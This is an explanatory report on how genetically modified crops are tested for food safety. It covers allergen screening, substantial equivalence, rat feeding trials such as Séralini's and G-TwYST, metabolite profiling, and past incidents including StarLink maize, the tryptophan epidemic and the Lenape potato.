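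Assessors look more closely at the protein the developer meant to add. A computer compares its sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, with the sequences of known allergens. Under the international guideline, a match of more than 35 percent over a stretch of 80 amino acids calls for further investigation. Laboratories also test whether stomach enzymes break the protein down, because many food allergens resist digestion. Laboratories may also feed mice large doses of the purified protein.

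Plants make some proteins in amounts too small for much of this testing. Re-Imagine Europa's *Reimagining Regulation for Accelerated Progress* (2026), a report that argues for simpler European rules, describes a soybean with a sunflower gene that helps it withstand drought. The gene's protein switches other genes on and off, and the plant makes so little of it that standard methods could hardly detect it. Several regulators in the Americas approved the soybean without a rat study, partly because people have long eaten sunflower. That history is good evidence about the protein but weaker evidence about the soybean genes it controls, so the comparison of whole plants matters more here.

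The developer grows the modified crop beside a conventional counterpart, a variety as genetically similar as possible but without the inserted gene. Field staff compare height, yield and disease, and laboratories measure nutrients and known toxins. According to *Challenges and opportunities in the regulatory landscape of genetically modified crops* (Garcia-Alonso, Alcalde and colleagues, 2025), the European Union requires developers of modified maize to grow, at minimum, the modified maize, its counterpart and three other conventional varieties at eight sites, with four plots of each per site. That makes 160 samples, and measuring about 80 substances in each gives 12,800 results, five times as many as a typical study outside the European Union.

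European assessors run two statistical tests on these results, one to check whether the modified maize differs from its counterpart and another to check whether it falls within the range of the other varieties. If the modified maize has more of some vitamin than its counterpart but no more than ordinary maize often has, the difference is unlikely to matter.

Finally, the European Union requires a 90-day rat study for each new single modification, even if the earlier steps gave no reason for suspicion. The table shows what each step can find.

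| Step | Hazards already on a list | Unintended effects it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted DNA | Resemblance to known toxins and allergens | An interrupted gene or an accidental protein |
| New protein | Toxicity and allergy | Very few, because the tests cover only the intended protein |
| Field comparison | Known weaknesses of the crop, such as a disease | Changes visible in the growing plant |
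| Composition | Known toxins and shortages of nutrients | A changed level of one of the measured substances |
| 90-day rat study | A specific harm, if an earlier step suggested one | Harm that is large, quick and visible in a rat |

An unknown toxin that does not alter the plant's appearance or any of the 80 measured substances could go undetected until the last step. That step would reveal it only if the rats ate enough of it to fall ill.

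### Comparing new foods with old ones

The comparative approach is called substantial equivalence. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, made the term standard in 1993 with *Safety Evaluation of Foods Derived by Modern Biotechnology*. It recommended comparing a new food with a similar one that people have long eaten safely, and concentrating further tests on the differences.

One of its examples is a potato with an added gene for the outer protein of a plant virus. Ordinary potatoes often catch such viruses, so people have been eating the protein for generations. The modified potato therefore counts as substantially equivalent to an infected one, as long as it does not contain far more of the protein. Assessors should still check the potato's main nutrients and its alkaloids, a group of natural poisons.

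The reasoning is sensible, but the OECD's definition is partly circular. A food counts as substantially equivalent if, among other things, assessors have concluded with reasonable certainty that it does no more harm than its counterpart. The OECD report's main conclusion is that a substantially equivalent food warrants no additional safety concern. On this reading, assessors have to judge a food's safety before they can use substantial equivalence to judge it.

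The US Food and Drug Administration had adopted a similar approach in a policy statement in May 1992. The agency treats food from a modified plant much like any other food and holds the producer responsible for its safety. A developer needs formal approval only for an added substance that differs significantly from those already in food. Otherwise, consulting the agency is voluntary, and a developer that does so submits a summary of its own data. If the agency is satisfied, it replies that it has no further questions, but this is not an approval. Developers have nearly always consulted. The agency proposed compulsory notification in 2001 but never completed the rule, and in 2024 it offered a similar voluntary process for genome-edited plants.

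The international guideline appears in *Codex Principles and Guidelines on Foods Derived from Biotechnology* (2003), published by Codex Alimentarius, which sets food standards for two United Nations agencies. Under the guideline, the comparison is a starting point and not a safety assessment in itself. The guideline does not bind governments directly, but according to the National Academies, a country that follows it complies with world trade rules on food safety. Later additions, collected in the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Foods Derived from Modern Biotechnology*, cover crops with altered nutrients and traces of crops that an importing country has not approved. The guideline is still the common basis for many national systems, including the European one, although the European Union completed a separate law in 2026 for plants made with new genomic techniques, according to the European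 Commission's *Plants section*.

### The argument in Nature

In *Oltre l' 'Equivalenza delle Sostanze'*, the Italian version of a commentary in *Nature*, Millstone, Brunner and Mayer (1999) argued that a modified food's chemical similarity to its natural counterpart is not adequate evidence of its safety. They called the concept of equivalence "pseudo-scientific" and objected that nobody had specified how large a difference would make two foods no longer equivalent. Without such a limit, no test can refute a claim of equivalence.

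Millstone and his co-authors also argued that scientists cannot predict a food's toxicity from its chemical composition. edie's *GM update food safety tests misguided say scientists* reports their comparison with wine. People have studied the chemistry and flavour of grapes for centuries, yet nobody understands how a grape's genes produce its flavour, so regulators should not assume that they can predict toxicity from a list of nutrients. They wanted biological tests of the food itself, including toxicity tests.

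The replies came within days. Miller (1999), a former American regulator, answered that the critics had misunderstood the term, which was regulatory shorthand, never meant as a scientific principle. Radford (1999) reported in the Guardian that five scientists, including the plant biologist Anthony Trewavas, had objected to the demand that modified crops pass the toxicity tests used for new drugs. Reuters (1999) quoted similar objections from scientists including Derek Burke, a former chair of the British committee that assessed new foods.

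Miller's answer clears the concept of the charge of bad science. But if equivalence is only a way of organising the work, a finding of equivalence is no evidence of safety beyond the measurements behind it. Regulators had sometimes given it more weight than that. Under a European law of 1997, a company could use a simplified procedure for a food that was substantially equivalent to an existing one. Schenkelaars Biotechnology Consultancy's *GM Food Crops and Application of Substantial Equivalence in the European Union* (2001) examined how this had worked for rapeseed, maize and a tomato. The European Union abandoned the simplified procedure for modified foods in 2003.

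The defenders had a good point about conventional crops. According to the OECD report, some countries monitored new varieties for a particular toxin, but breeders' varieties had generally had no systematic safety assessment. If composition cannot predict toxicity, that applies to new conventionally bred potatoes as well as modified ones. This is a reason to treat the two alike, which a regulator could do by testing both or neither.

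*Recasting "Substantial Equivalence"* (Levidow, Murphy and Carr, 2007) studies how the controversy reshaped the concept on both sides of the Atlantic. Two changes in the European Union's present rules meet part of the criticism, but neither helps with a substance that nobody measures. The second of the EU's two statistical tests sets a numerical limit for equivalence, based on the variation among conventional varieties, so a crop can fail it. Developers of herbicide-tolerant crops must also analyse plants sprayed with the herbicide, which answers another complaint, about Monsanto's soybean.

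### Why a rat cannot eat a hundred times the normal dose

In a whole-food feeding study, the animals eat the complete food, so toxicologists cannot give the very large doses they use to test a single chemical.

A 60-kilogram person who lives mainly on maize might eat 300 grams of it a day, or 5 grams per kilogram of body weight. A 400-gram rat eats about 20 grams of feed a day. If a third of that is maize, the rat gets about 17 grams per kilogram, a little over three times the person's dose. To get a hundred times the person's dose, it would have to eat 200 grams of maize a day, half its own weight.

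Adding more maize to the feed also leaves less room for the other ingredients a rat needs, so if the animals fall ill, the cause may be a poor diet. Most studies use 33 percent maize. Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies*, fed rats 50 percent maize for 90 days without signs of nutritional imbalance, but they had to adjust the other ingredients. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses modified crops for the European Union, explained in its *Assessment of genetically modified maize 1507 × MIR162 × MON810 × NK603* (2021) that it wanted more evidence before accepting 50 percent as a standard.

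The usual hundredfold safety margin makes no sense for a staple food either. If rats stay healthy on a diet of 50 percent maize, that margin would limit maize to half a percent of the human diet, a standard that no staple maize could meet, modified or not.

Toxicologists test the intended new protein by purifying it and giving animals a large dose. They can't do this for an unintended substance without first knowing what it is.

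### The potato experiment

In August 1998 the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said on British television that genetically modified potatoes had slightly stunted the growth of rats and affected their immune systems. His institute suspended him, and the case became a public scandal. Pusztai and the pathologist Stanley Ewen published part of the work in The Lancet in October 1999.

The potatoes contained a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that protects plants against insects. Ewen and Pusztai compared three diets, each in a raw and a boiled version. The first contained the modified potatoes, the second the unmodified parent variety, and the third the parent variety with snowdrop lectin mixed in. Each group of six rats ate its diet for ten days.

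Adding the lectin to ordinary potatoes was a good way to look for an unintended effect of the modification, because if the lectin alone was harmful, these potatoes should do as much damage as the modified ones. Ewen and Pusztai attributed a thickening of the stomach lining mainly to the lectin. But they thought the rest of the inserted DNA, or the process of inserting it, might have contributed to changes in the small intestine and the caecum, a pouch at the start of the large intestine.

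The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, had already reviewed Pusztai's earlier data and found the work flawed in design, execution and analysis. The diets were low in protein, and raw potato is bad for rats even when it is unmodified. More seriously, the modified potatoes differed from the parent variety in more than the lectin. Potatoes regrown from cells in a laboratory often vary, so the insertion may not have caused these differences.

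With six rats in each group, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a large effect, a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations in a measured quantity. It could have revealed serious gut damage within ten days, but not diseases that develop slowly. It may have found a real difference between these particular potatoes, but it was not good evidence that genetic modification in general was the cause.

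### Séralini and the tumours

In 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and his colleagues reported that rats fed NK603 maize or given Roundup developed tumours and died earlier than other rats. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editor found no fraud but considered the results inconclusive. *Republished study* (Séralini, Clair and colleagues, 2014) presented the experiment again in another journal, whose editor stated that publication implied no judgement of the content.

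The experiment lasted two years and used 200 rats, ten of each sex in each group. Three groups of each sex ate NK603 at different doses, three ate NK603 that farmers had sprayed with Roundup, and three had Roundup in their drinking water. The control group ate conventional maize. Séralini and colleagues reported that treated males had more liver and kidney damage than the controls, and that treated females died at two to three times the control group's rate. The most widely discussed result was the number of females with mammary tumours. Five of the ten control females had them, and the table gives the figures for the treated groups.

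| Females with mammary tumours, out of ten | Lowest dose | Middle dose | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NK603 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| NK603 sprayed with Roundup | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Roundup in water | 9 | 10 | 9 |

Groups of ten are too small for these numbers to show much. Five of the ten controls had tumours, so even nine out of ten in a treated group is not a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.14 by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts). Ten out of ten is significant (*p* = 0.03), but the only group in which all ten had tumours ate no modified maize, and the difference is no longer significant after correcting for nine comparisons.

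Chance could explain why every treated group had more tumours than the controls, because all nine comparisons use the same ten control rats. If those ten happened to be unusually healthy, every treated group would look worse. The earlier deaths and earlier tumours that Séralini and colleagues reported have the same weakness.

Séralini and colleagues replied that they had designed a study of long-term toxicity, not of cancer, and so had no reason to use the 50 rats per group that cancer studies require. They had taken blood from as many rats per group as Monsanto had in its 90-day study, and had used the same strain, the Sprague-Dawley. This is a fair defence of the blood tests, and a fair criticism of anyone who accepted Monsanto's study but rejected theirs only for its size. But it doesn't make the tumour counts more informative, because females of this strain often develop mammary tumours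 without any treatment.

They also suggested that Roundup acts on hormones, which could explain why the effects did not rise steadily with dose. That is possible, but the experiment was too small to distinguish an irregular effect from random variation. Their conclusion that regulators should require two-year trials does not depend on the tumour finding being correct, and the European Union later funded such a trial.

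### The European trials

The first of two large European projects, GRACE, tested MON810, an insect-resistant maize. *Ninety-day oral toxicity studies on two genetically modified maize MON810 varieties* (Zeljenková, Ambrušová and colleagues, 2014) reports two trials with 160 rats each. In each trial, the researchers fed each of five diets to 16 males and 16 females. Two diets contained modified maize, one at 11 percent and the other at 33 percent. One contained its conventional counterpart, and two contained other conventional varieties. The researchers chose the group size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, and assumed that smaller differences were unlikely to matter for health.

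In one trial, males on both modified diets had significantly higher blood urea than the controls, and high urea can be a sign of kidney trouble. But males fed the two extra conventional varieties also had higher urea than the controls, so the control group's level was probably just low. Without those two groups, the modified maize would have appeared harmful.

Another difference in the same trial was harder to explain. The females' thymus, an organ of the immune system, made up 0.132 percent of body weight in the control group, 0.152 percent at the lower dose of modified maize and 0.160 percent at the higher. Neither conventional variety produced a significant increase. Pathologists found nothing wrong with the organ under the microscope, and the males showed no increase. The difference is probably harmless, but interpreting a result that nobody predicted depends heavily on judgement.

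Critics complained that the researchers had dismissed other differences too quickly, including lower blood protein, higher blood sugar and a lighter pancreas. Steinberg (2014), in *Response to a report and press release by Bauer-Panskus and Then (2014)*, answered objections from Testbiotech, a German organisation critical of modified crops. A repeat experiment was more informative than the exchange of letters. Zeljenková, Aláčová and colleagues (2016), in *One-year oral toxicity study on a genetically modified maize MON810 variety*, fed one of the two varieties to rats for a year, with 20 of each sex per group, and found none of the three changes the critics had emphasised.

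The one-year trial produced 21 significant differences in 609 comparisons, fewer than the 30 expected by chance alone. Other standard statistical methods gave between 11 and 39 for the same data.

In the second project, G-TwYST, Steinberg and colleagues tested NK603 again. They ran two 90-day trials and a two-year trial with five diets, including NK603 that farmers had sprayed once with Roundup. In the two-year trial they followed 50 rats of each sex per group to the end and another 20 for one year. They chose a different strain, the Wistar Han, because it develops fewer tumours without treatment.

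Mammary tumours occurred in 44 percent of the control females. The pathologists counted 22 of these tumours in the control group, 25 in the group fed the higher dose of NK603, and 19 in the group fed the higher dose of sprayed NK603. The sample-size formula for comparing two groups gives this trial about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 44 to 72 percent of females. In Séralini's experiment, 73 percent of the females that ate modified maize had tumours. So if NK603 had caused an increase that large in these rats, the trial would probably have detected it.

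The one awkward result was that males on the higher dose of sprayed NK603 died significantly more often than the controls. Pituitary tumours killed 17 of them and 12 of the controls, although about the same proportion of each group had such a tumour (58 and 62 percent). Steinberg and colleagues pointed out that these males had gained a lot of weight in the second year, and that overfed rats are known to get these tumours earlier and die younger. This plausibly explains how they died, but not why this group gained the weight. Chance is a reasonable explanation, because the researchers compared four modified diets with the control diet in each sex, and eight independent comparisons would have about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm. Females on the same diet died less often than the controls, though not significantly so.

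In one of the 90-day trials, all four groups of females on NK603 had less oestradiol, a sex hormone, than the controls. The researchers judged this harmless because the organs that respond to the hormone looked normal. All four groups shared one control group, so the objection to Séralini's tumour counts also applies to treating the lower oestradiol levels as support for the suspicion that Roundup disturbs hormones.

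The G-TwYST trial could not settle every claim about Roundup. All its diets, including the control diet, contained 30 to 140 micrograms of glyphosate per kilogram. Séralini's lowest dose was 0.05 micrograms per litre of drinking water. If glyphosate harmed rats at such low doses, the control rats would have been harmed too, and comparing the groups would not have revealed it.

### What a clean rat study is worth

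A small or imprecise study can miss a real harm, so Steinberg and colleagues added equivalence tests. In these tests, they assumed that the modified maize had a relevant effect unless the data were precise enough to show that any difference from conventional maize fell within set limits. They based the limits on the normal variation among rats fed conventional maize in GRACE. They had no such data for rats aged one or two years, so they relied on expert opinion for those ages.

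Of 3,472 ordinary comparisons, about 5 percent or fewer were statistically significant, no more than expected by chance. This is evidence against a broad effect on the rats' health. But chance alone would produce about 170 significant results, so one real effect would not noticeably change the total.

Rare harms are even harder to find. Steinberg and colleagues calculated that if an outcome such as a tumour normally occurs in 1 percent of rats, the modified maize would have to make it 16 times as common for the two-year trial to detect the increase reliably. Doubling the groups to 100 animals of each sex would only reduce this to nine times. For most measured quantities, such as organ weights, a 90-day study with eight cages per group can detect a change of about 30 percent.

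Both projects concluded that rat studies add nothing useful unless an earlier step has suggested a particular harm to look for. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues, most of whom work for seed companies, agree, and say that the European Commission made the 90-day study compulsory to win over member states. They complain that EFSA rarely grants exemptions. In one case, EFSA had accepted a rat study of TC1507 maize before the crop's approval in 2004, but after 2015 it asked for a new one because the old study did not follow its latest guidance. Re-Imagine Europa also objects to the number of animals used and wants EFSA's experts to decide when a study is needed. As of March 2026, the 90-day study was still compulsory.

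The researchers' case is reasonable on cost and animal welfare, but the two projects could not test it fully. They fed rats two kinds of maize that had already passed the earlier steps, and found nothing wrong. Neither project fed rats a food with a hazard that those steps miss, which is how one would learn whether rats can reveal it. The statistical power calculations support the researchers' conclusion better, because they show that a rat study would detect only a fairly large harm. But this also means that a rat study that finds no harm is weak evidence of safety, and regulators should not present it to the public as stronger evidence.

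EFSA's 2021 assessment of a maize that combined four modifications shows how experts deal with a single unexpected result. The assessment drew on an earlier 90-day study of one of the four, MON810, in which one female rat on a diet with 33 percent MON810 developed a malignant mammary tumour. EFSA concluded that the tumour was incidental, since rats of that age and strain sometimes get such tumours. Almost any toxicologist would agree, but if the maize did cause a rare cancer, the first case would probably look much like an incidental one.

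### Looking without a list

Scientists can also search for unintended effects through untargeted profiling, which means measuring as much of the plant's chemistry as possible without choosing the substances beforehand. Laboratories can record the activity of thousands of genes, or use mass spectrometers, which sort molecules by mass, to detect thousands of proteins or metabolites, the small molecules that a plant makes. An unknown toxin might appear as a signal in the modified maize that is absent from its unmodified counterpart, even if nobody knows what the substance is.

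The method can still miss some substances. A solvent that extracts sugars may leave fats behind, and a substance can be harmful at a level too low for the instrument to detect. But these gaps come from the equipment, and a laboratory can reduce them by adding a second method, which is easier than trying to imagine a new hazard.

Deciding which differences matter is much harder than finding them. If a laboratory compares 5,000 metabolites at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 250 will appear to differ by chance even if none really do. Corrections for multiple comparisons can remove most of these, but many of the remaining differences will be real and harmless. The OECD's report gives the example of a tomato's vitamin C content, which changes with ripeness, sunlight and the fruit's position on the vine.

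In 2016 Robin Mesnage, who had worked on Séralini's rat study, and his colleagues reported that 117 proteins and 91 metabolites differed between NK603 maize and its conventional counterpart. The largest change was a 28-fold increase in cadaverine, a substance that also forms in decaying meat, and they suggested that it might be harmful in some circumstances. But they had not compared NK603 with a wide range of other varieties, so their data could not show whether its cadaverine level was unusual for maize. The rats in G-TwYST ate NK603 for two years without any clear sign of poisoning, which is some reassurance about the amounts in that crop.

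Researchers can also look for early signs of harm in the animals. *Expression profiling of key pathways in rat liver* examined rats from the one-year MON810 trial. It found no relevant changes in selected genes involved in DNA damage, inflammation or cell death. In males, the activity of some genes that respond to badly folded proteins had changed, but the researchers could not attribute this to the inserted gene. They had chosen the pathways in advance, so the study made the list of harms to check longer but still relied on a list.

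The National Academies proposed in 2016 that regulators use profiling to decide which crops need further tests. A laboratory would compare a new crop's profile with those of a range of varieties that people already eat. If the profile fell within their range, apart from the intended change, the crop would need little more testing. If the crop contained something outside the range, toxicologists would investigate that substance. The proposal would also apply to conventionally bred crops with new traits, which answers the old complaint that regulators treat genetically modified and conventional crops unequally.

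Comparing a crop with a reference range can show that it is unusual without anyone naming a hazard, but it can't show whether the crop is harmful. A substance may be harmless even if it falls outside the range, and substances within the range can still make some people ill, as peanut proteins do. The result also depends on which reference varieties are used. Many harmless crops would fall outside a range based on only three varieties, but hardly any crop would fall outside one based on three hundred that included a few unusually toxic ones.

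European rules do not require untargeted profiling, and recent reform proposals would reduce the data required. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues want EFSA to accept the smaller composition studies that other countries use, and to stop demanding separate studies when breeders cross two approved crops. They argue that thirty years of composition studies have found no unexpected changes in commercial modified crops. Re-Imagine Europa wants assessors to make more use of the OECD's reference documents, which list the important nutrients and toxins of each crop. Both changes would save money, and the record of past studies supports them for familiar kinds of modification. That record is weaker evidence about substances that none of the studies measured, or about new kinds of crop such as the drought-tolerant soybean, whose added protein controls other genes.

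## What do past food incidents and decades of eating modified crops show?

We can compare hazard lists with what happened in past food incidents. For each incident, we can ask whether anyone had listed the hazard, which check found it, and how many people had eaten the food by then. Four well-known cases involve genetic modification, and a fifth involves a potato from an ordinary breeding programme.

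### A soybean with a Brazil nut protein

Soybeans contain little methionine, an amino acid that people and animals need. The American seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred therefore gave a soybean the gene for a methionine-rich protein from the Brazil nut. Some people are allergic to Brazil nuts, and this protein might have been the cause.

Nordlee, Taylor and colleagues (1996), in *Identification of a Brazil-nut allergen in transgenic soybeans*, tested the modified soybean with the help of people allergic to Brazil nuts. Allergic people usually carry IgE antibodies that bind to the protein they react to. IgE from eight of nine subjects bound to the Brazil nut protein in the modified soybean. Three subjects also had skin-prick tests, and all three reacted to the modified soybean but not to ordinary soybean.

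Pioneer, which had paid for the research, dropped the soybean long before any product reached the market, according to TIEE, an ecology teaching journal. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) explains that the company did so because nobody could guarantee the soybean would stay out of human food.

This test was easy to design because the source of the gene suggested the hazard, and patients with the allergy could supply blood. Lehrer and Reese, in *Biosafety of Genetically Modified Plants and Microorganisms*, describe such cases as relatively straightforward. A protein that people have never eaten is harder to assess because nobody is yet allergic to it, and no animal test has been shown to predict food allergy in people.

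### StarLink maize

StarLink was an insect-resistant maize that contained Cry9c, a bacterial protein. Cry9c shared some features with known food allergens, including slow digestion in simulated stomach fluid, so in May 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) licensed StarLink for animal feed and industrial use but not for human food.

In September 2000 a laboratory working for environmental groups found StarLink DNA in taco shells. Food companies recalled products, and CBS News reported that the manufacturer and the government bought up the entire crop. The licence had relied on farmers and merchants keeping StarLink separate from other maize. After the discovery, the US Department of Agriculture pointed out that the trade routinely mixed maize after harvest. The assessors had listed allergy as a possible risk but badly underestimated how easily the maize could reach people, even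 though another part of the government knew how the grain trade worked.

Consumers then began reporting illnesses. The American public health agency's *Investigation of Human Health Effects* (CDC, 2001) examined reports from 51 people. The investigators excluded 23 of them, including 12 whose meal companions also had stomach trouble, which suggested an infection. The other 28 had symptoms consistent with an allergic reaction, and 17 of them gave blood samples.

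The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested the blood for IgE against Cry9c. For comparison, it used 21 samples that CDC staff had given before anyone grew StarLink. A sample counted as positive if its reading was more than 2.5 times the average reading of the comparison samples. In the first run, the threshold was 0.245, and the highest reading from a person who had reported a reaction was 0.107. No one tested positive in any run, and a university laboratory found much the same pattern.

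The laboratory had no blood from anyone known to be allergic to Cry9c, so it could not show that the test would recognise such a person. The test did detect antibodies in goats immunised with Cry9c, and the same method correctly identified people with cat, grass and peanut allergies. GMWatch's *Problems with StarLink allergy study* (2001) describes how Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, disputed the study. Even if the test was perfect, the reasoning behind the rule of three means that 17 negative results are compatible with up to about one in six people like those tested being allergic. The results make it unlikely that StarLink caused most of the reported reactions, but they cannot show that it caused none.

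The stomach-fluid test that raised concern about Cry9c imitates a very acidic stomach. The stomach's main digestive enzyme stops working when acidity is low, as it can be in infants, old people and people who take acid-reducing medicine. The National Academies cite a study in which children with acid reflux who took such medicine were about 1.7 times as likely to have a diagnosed food allergy as those who did not. The medicine may not be the cause, but a protein that breaks down in the standard test may still survive in some people's stomachs. After StarLink, the EPA stopped approving such crops for animal feed alone.

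### Peas that provoked immune reactions in mice

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gave peas a gene from the common bean. The gene produces a protein that people already eat in beans and that stops weevils from digesting starch. In 2005 Vanessa Prescott and colleagues reported that mice fed the modified peas developed immune reactions to the protein, while mice fed the version from beans did not. The pea plants had processed the protein slightly differently than bean plants do after making it. CSIRO abandoned the project, and the peas never went on sale.

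In 2013 another team, led from Vienna, published new mouse experiments. These mice also reacted to the protein from beans, and the modified peas were no more allergenic than beans or ordinary peas. Thomas Higgins of CSIRO took part in both studies. If the later result is right, the first team had seen a reaction that mice can have to ordinary legumes, not a new danger from the modification. Neither study can show whether the peas would have caused allergies in people.

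Still, the concern behind the first study was reasonable. Scientific American's *The Risks on the Table* explains that modified plants often make too little of a new protein for feeding studies, so researchers produce it in bacteria instead. If the plant alters the protein in a way that bacteria do not, tests on the bacterial version could miss the difference. The Australian researchers found the possible problem because they fed mice the actual peas and looked for immune reactions.

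### The tryptophan epidemic

In the 1980s many Americans took pills of tryptophan, an amino acid found in ordinary food, for insomnia, premenstrual symptoms or depression. In 1989 doctors in New Mexico noticed that some users had severe muscle pain and very high numbers of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. The new illness became known as eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome. It could damage the nerves, skin and lungs, and some people stayed ill after they stopped taking the pills.

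The authorities acted quickly once they knew. Archer (1991), an FDA official, told Congress that the agency heard of the problem on 7 November 1989, when 30 cases had been reported. It warned the public four days later and requested a recall on 17 November. Fewer than 1 percent of the cases began after that, but by then the pills had harmed many people. FDA later reported more than 1,500 cases and at least 37 deaths, and considered the true number of cases much higher. Campaigners have put the toll at 5,000 to 10,000 people ill and about 100 dead.

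Nobody had listed the hazard. The suspect tryptophan met the official American purity standard and had tested negative for bacteria, viruses, radioactivity and 37 elements, according to a consultants' report described in the trade newsletter Pink Sheet. Those tests would not have detected a trace of an unfamiliar organic compound. The FDA had questioned the safety of amino acid supplements since 1972, but its concerns were about the amino acids themselves. It had tried to seize tryptophan pills, lost in court and largely given up because, as Archer put it, such cases "appeared to be not winnable so long as no health problem existed".

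Belongia, Hedberg and colleagues (1990) traced the pills to their manufacturers in *An investigation of the cause of the eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome*. Of the 30 patients whose source they could identify, 29 had taken tryptophan made by the Japanese company Showa Denko, compared with 21 of 35 users who had not fallen ill. Showa Denko made its tryptophan by growing bacteria in vats. A chemical analysis found one unidentified substance in 9 of 12 batches that patients had used, but in only 3 of 11 batches used by the comparison group.

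#### Did the modified bacteria cause it?

Showa Denko had recently introduced a genetically engineered strain of bacteria, Strain V, to produce more tryptophan. It had also reduced the amount of powdered carbon it used to remove impurities. Belongia and colleagues found that both changes were more common in the batches that patients had taken:

| Change in production | Odds ratio (1 means no association) | 95 percent confidence interval |
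|---|---|---|
| Less powdered carbon | 9.0 | 1.1 to 84.6 |
| Strain V | 6.0 | 0.8 to 51.8 |

The intervals overlap almost completely, so it is unclear from these figures which change mattered more. The company also tended to make both changes in the same batches (the correlation was 0.78). To separate their effects, investigators would have needed many batches with the new strain and the usual carbon, or the old strain and less carbon.

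GMWatch's *A deadly epidemic and its link to genetic engineering* argues that the modified bacteria caused the epidemic. The usual reply is that some cases came before both the epidemic and the manufacturing changes, as *Eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome* (Auerbach and Falk, 1991) noted. A critic published by the New Zealand news site Scoop answers that those early cases, about 100, came from earlier engineered strains at the same company. If so, the early cases do not rule out genetic engineering as the cause, but they do not show that it was the cause either.

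The FDA was not certain that a contaminant caused the disease. Rats given the main suspect, a compound called EBT, developed some but not all features of the disease, and rats given tryptophan without EBT had some of the same tissue damage. Similar illnesses had occurred in people who took a related supplement made without fermentation. The agency concluded in 2001 that the cause could be tryptophan, an impurity, or a combination of the two with some other factor. A contaminant is still the most natural explanation for a sudden epidemic concentrated in one company's product, but its origin is unresolved. A strain that made more of it and a filter that removed less of it could both have contributed.

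A chemistry page from the University of Bristol states that the new tryptophan needed no further safety tests because it was considered essentially equivalent to the old kind. Critics therefore often cite the case as a warning against substantial equivalence. But Archer's account suggests that the pills had reached the market without an effective safety review regardless of which bacteria were used, so the episode was also a failure of supplement regulation.

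Doctors identified the problem within about a year after the suspect batches were made, mainly because the disease was unusual. Doctors also noticed the harm from diethylstilbestrol because the cancer it caused was rare.

### The Lenape potato

All potatoes contain glycoalkaloids, natural poisons that protect the plant. *Genetic and Environmental Control of Potato Glycoalkaloids* cites a proposed safety limit of 20 to 25 milligrams per 100 grams of potato and cases of illness at 40 milligrams. In the 1960s, American breeders produced a variety called Lenape by conventional crossing. According to an account quoted in CooksInfo's *Lenape potatoes*, two Canadians discovered its very high glycoalkaloid levels "quite by accident" in 1969, after one of them ate some and became ill. The US Department of Agriculture and a Pennsylvania research station withdrew the variety in February 1970 and put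 its glycoalkaloid content at about twice the usual level.

Lenape's poison was a known hazard, and a chemical test could have detected the excess before farmers planted the variety. In the 1980s, Sweden banned another conventionally bred potato because of its glycoalkaloids. Scientific American describes a conventionally bred celery that gave a farm worker painful blisters. Breeders had selected it for disease resistance without realising how much of an irritant came with that trait.

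### Which checks worked

| Food | Was the hazard on a list? | What revealed the problem? | Known human harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil nut soybean | Yes | Blood and skin tests before sale | None |
| StarLink maize | Yes, but assessors underestimated accidental mixing | Protein tests before approval, then a DNA test of taco shells | 28 possible reactions, none confirmed |
| Peas with a bean protein | Allergy was, but not the altered protein | An experiment on mice before sale | None |
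| Tryptophan pills | No | Illness in users | More than 1,500 cases and at least 37 deaths |
| Lenape potato | The poison was well known, but checks missed the high level | Illness in one person, then chemical analysis | At least one case |

In the first three cases, researchers were looking for allergy and had tests designed to find it. Nobody was looking for the tryptophan contaminant, and it was found only because people became ill. The potato case falls in between, because the hazard was known but nobody checked for it in time to prevent harm.

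Five cases are too few to show how often such checks fail. They are not a random sample either, because a strange disease traced to a single supplier is much more likely to be recorded than a slight increase in a common illness. Successful checks may also be missing from the record, because a company that abandons a product early has little reason to publish the results.

Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately adding a hazard and checking whether a test detects it. The National Academies describe a trial in which researchers gave rice the gene for a toxic bean protein and fed it to rats for 90 days. These rats showed no meaningful differences from rats fed ordinary rice, although adding a large extra dose of the protein affected the rats' organs. Either the rice contained too little of the toxin to do harm, or the feeding study was too insensitive to detect the harm.

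We also cannot tell from the incidents whether genetic modification or conventional breeding produces more surprises, because breeders have released far more conventional varieties, while regulators have examined modified ones much more closely. An earlier National Academies committee concluded in 2004 that both can cause unintended effects, and that the probability of these effects from genetic engineering falls within the range for conventional methods. That range is wide, so the conclusion does not mean that every modified crop is as safe as every conventional one.

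### Disease trends since 1996

When farmers in the United States began growing modified soybeans and maize commercially in 1996, some critics were already worried about long-term illness. The campaigner Jeffrey Smith wrote in 2003 that diabetes had risen by 33 percent between 1990 and 1998, and that nobody knew whether modified food was responsible because nobody had looked. Six of those eight years came before the crops were on the market, but his complaint about the lack of research was fair.

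The National Academies compared disease trends in North America with those in Britain and Western Europe, where people eat far less modified food. If these foods caused a lot of disease, North American rates should have started rising faster than European ones after 1996.

| Condition | North American trend | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers overall | Some types rose and others fell, with no obvious change after 1996 | Similar patterns in Britain |
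| Breast cancer | Rose between 1980 and 2010 | Similar increase in Western Europe |
| Chronic kidney disease | Rose from about 12 to 14 percent of Americans by 1999–2004, then stayed roughly level | No European comparison, but the population was ageing |
| Obesity | Rose until about 2009, then levelled off | No faster after 1996 than before |
| Coeliac disease | Diagnoses began rising before 1996 | Similar increase in Britain |
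| Childhood food allergy | Rose | British hospital admissions rose at about the same rate |
| Autism | Diagnoses rose sharply from the early 1990s | Similar pattern in Britain |

Another explanation for the coeliac result is that gluten from wheat, rye and barley triggers the disease, and no company had sold modified versions of these cereals when the report appeared.

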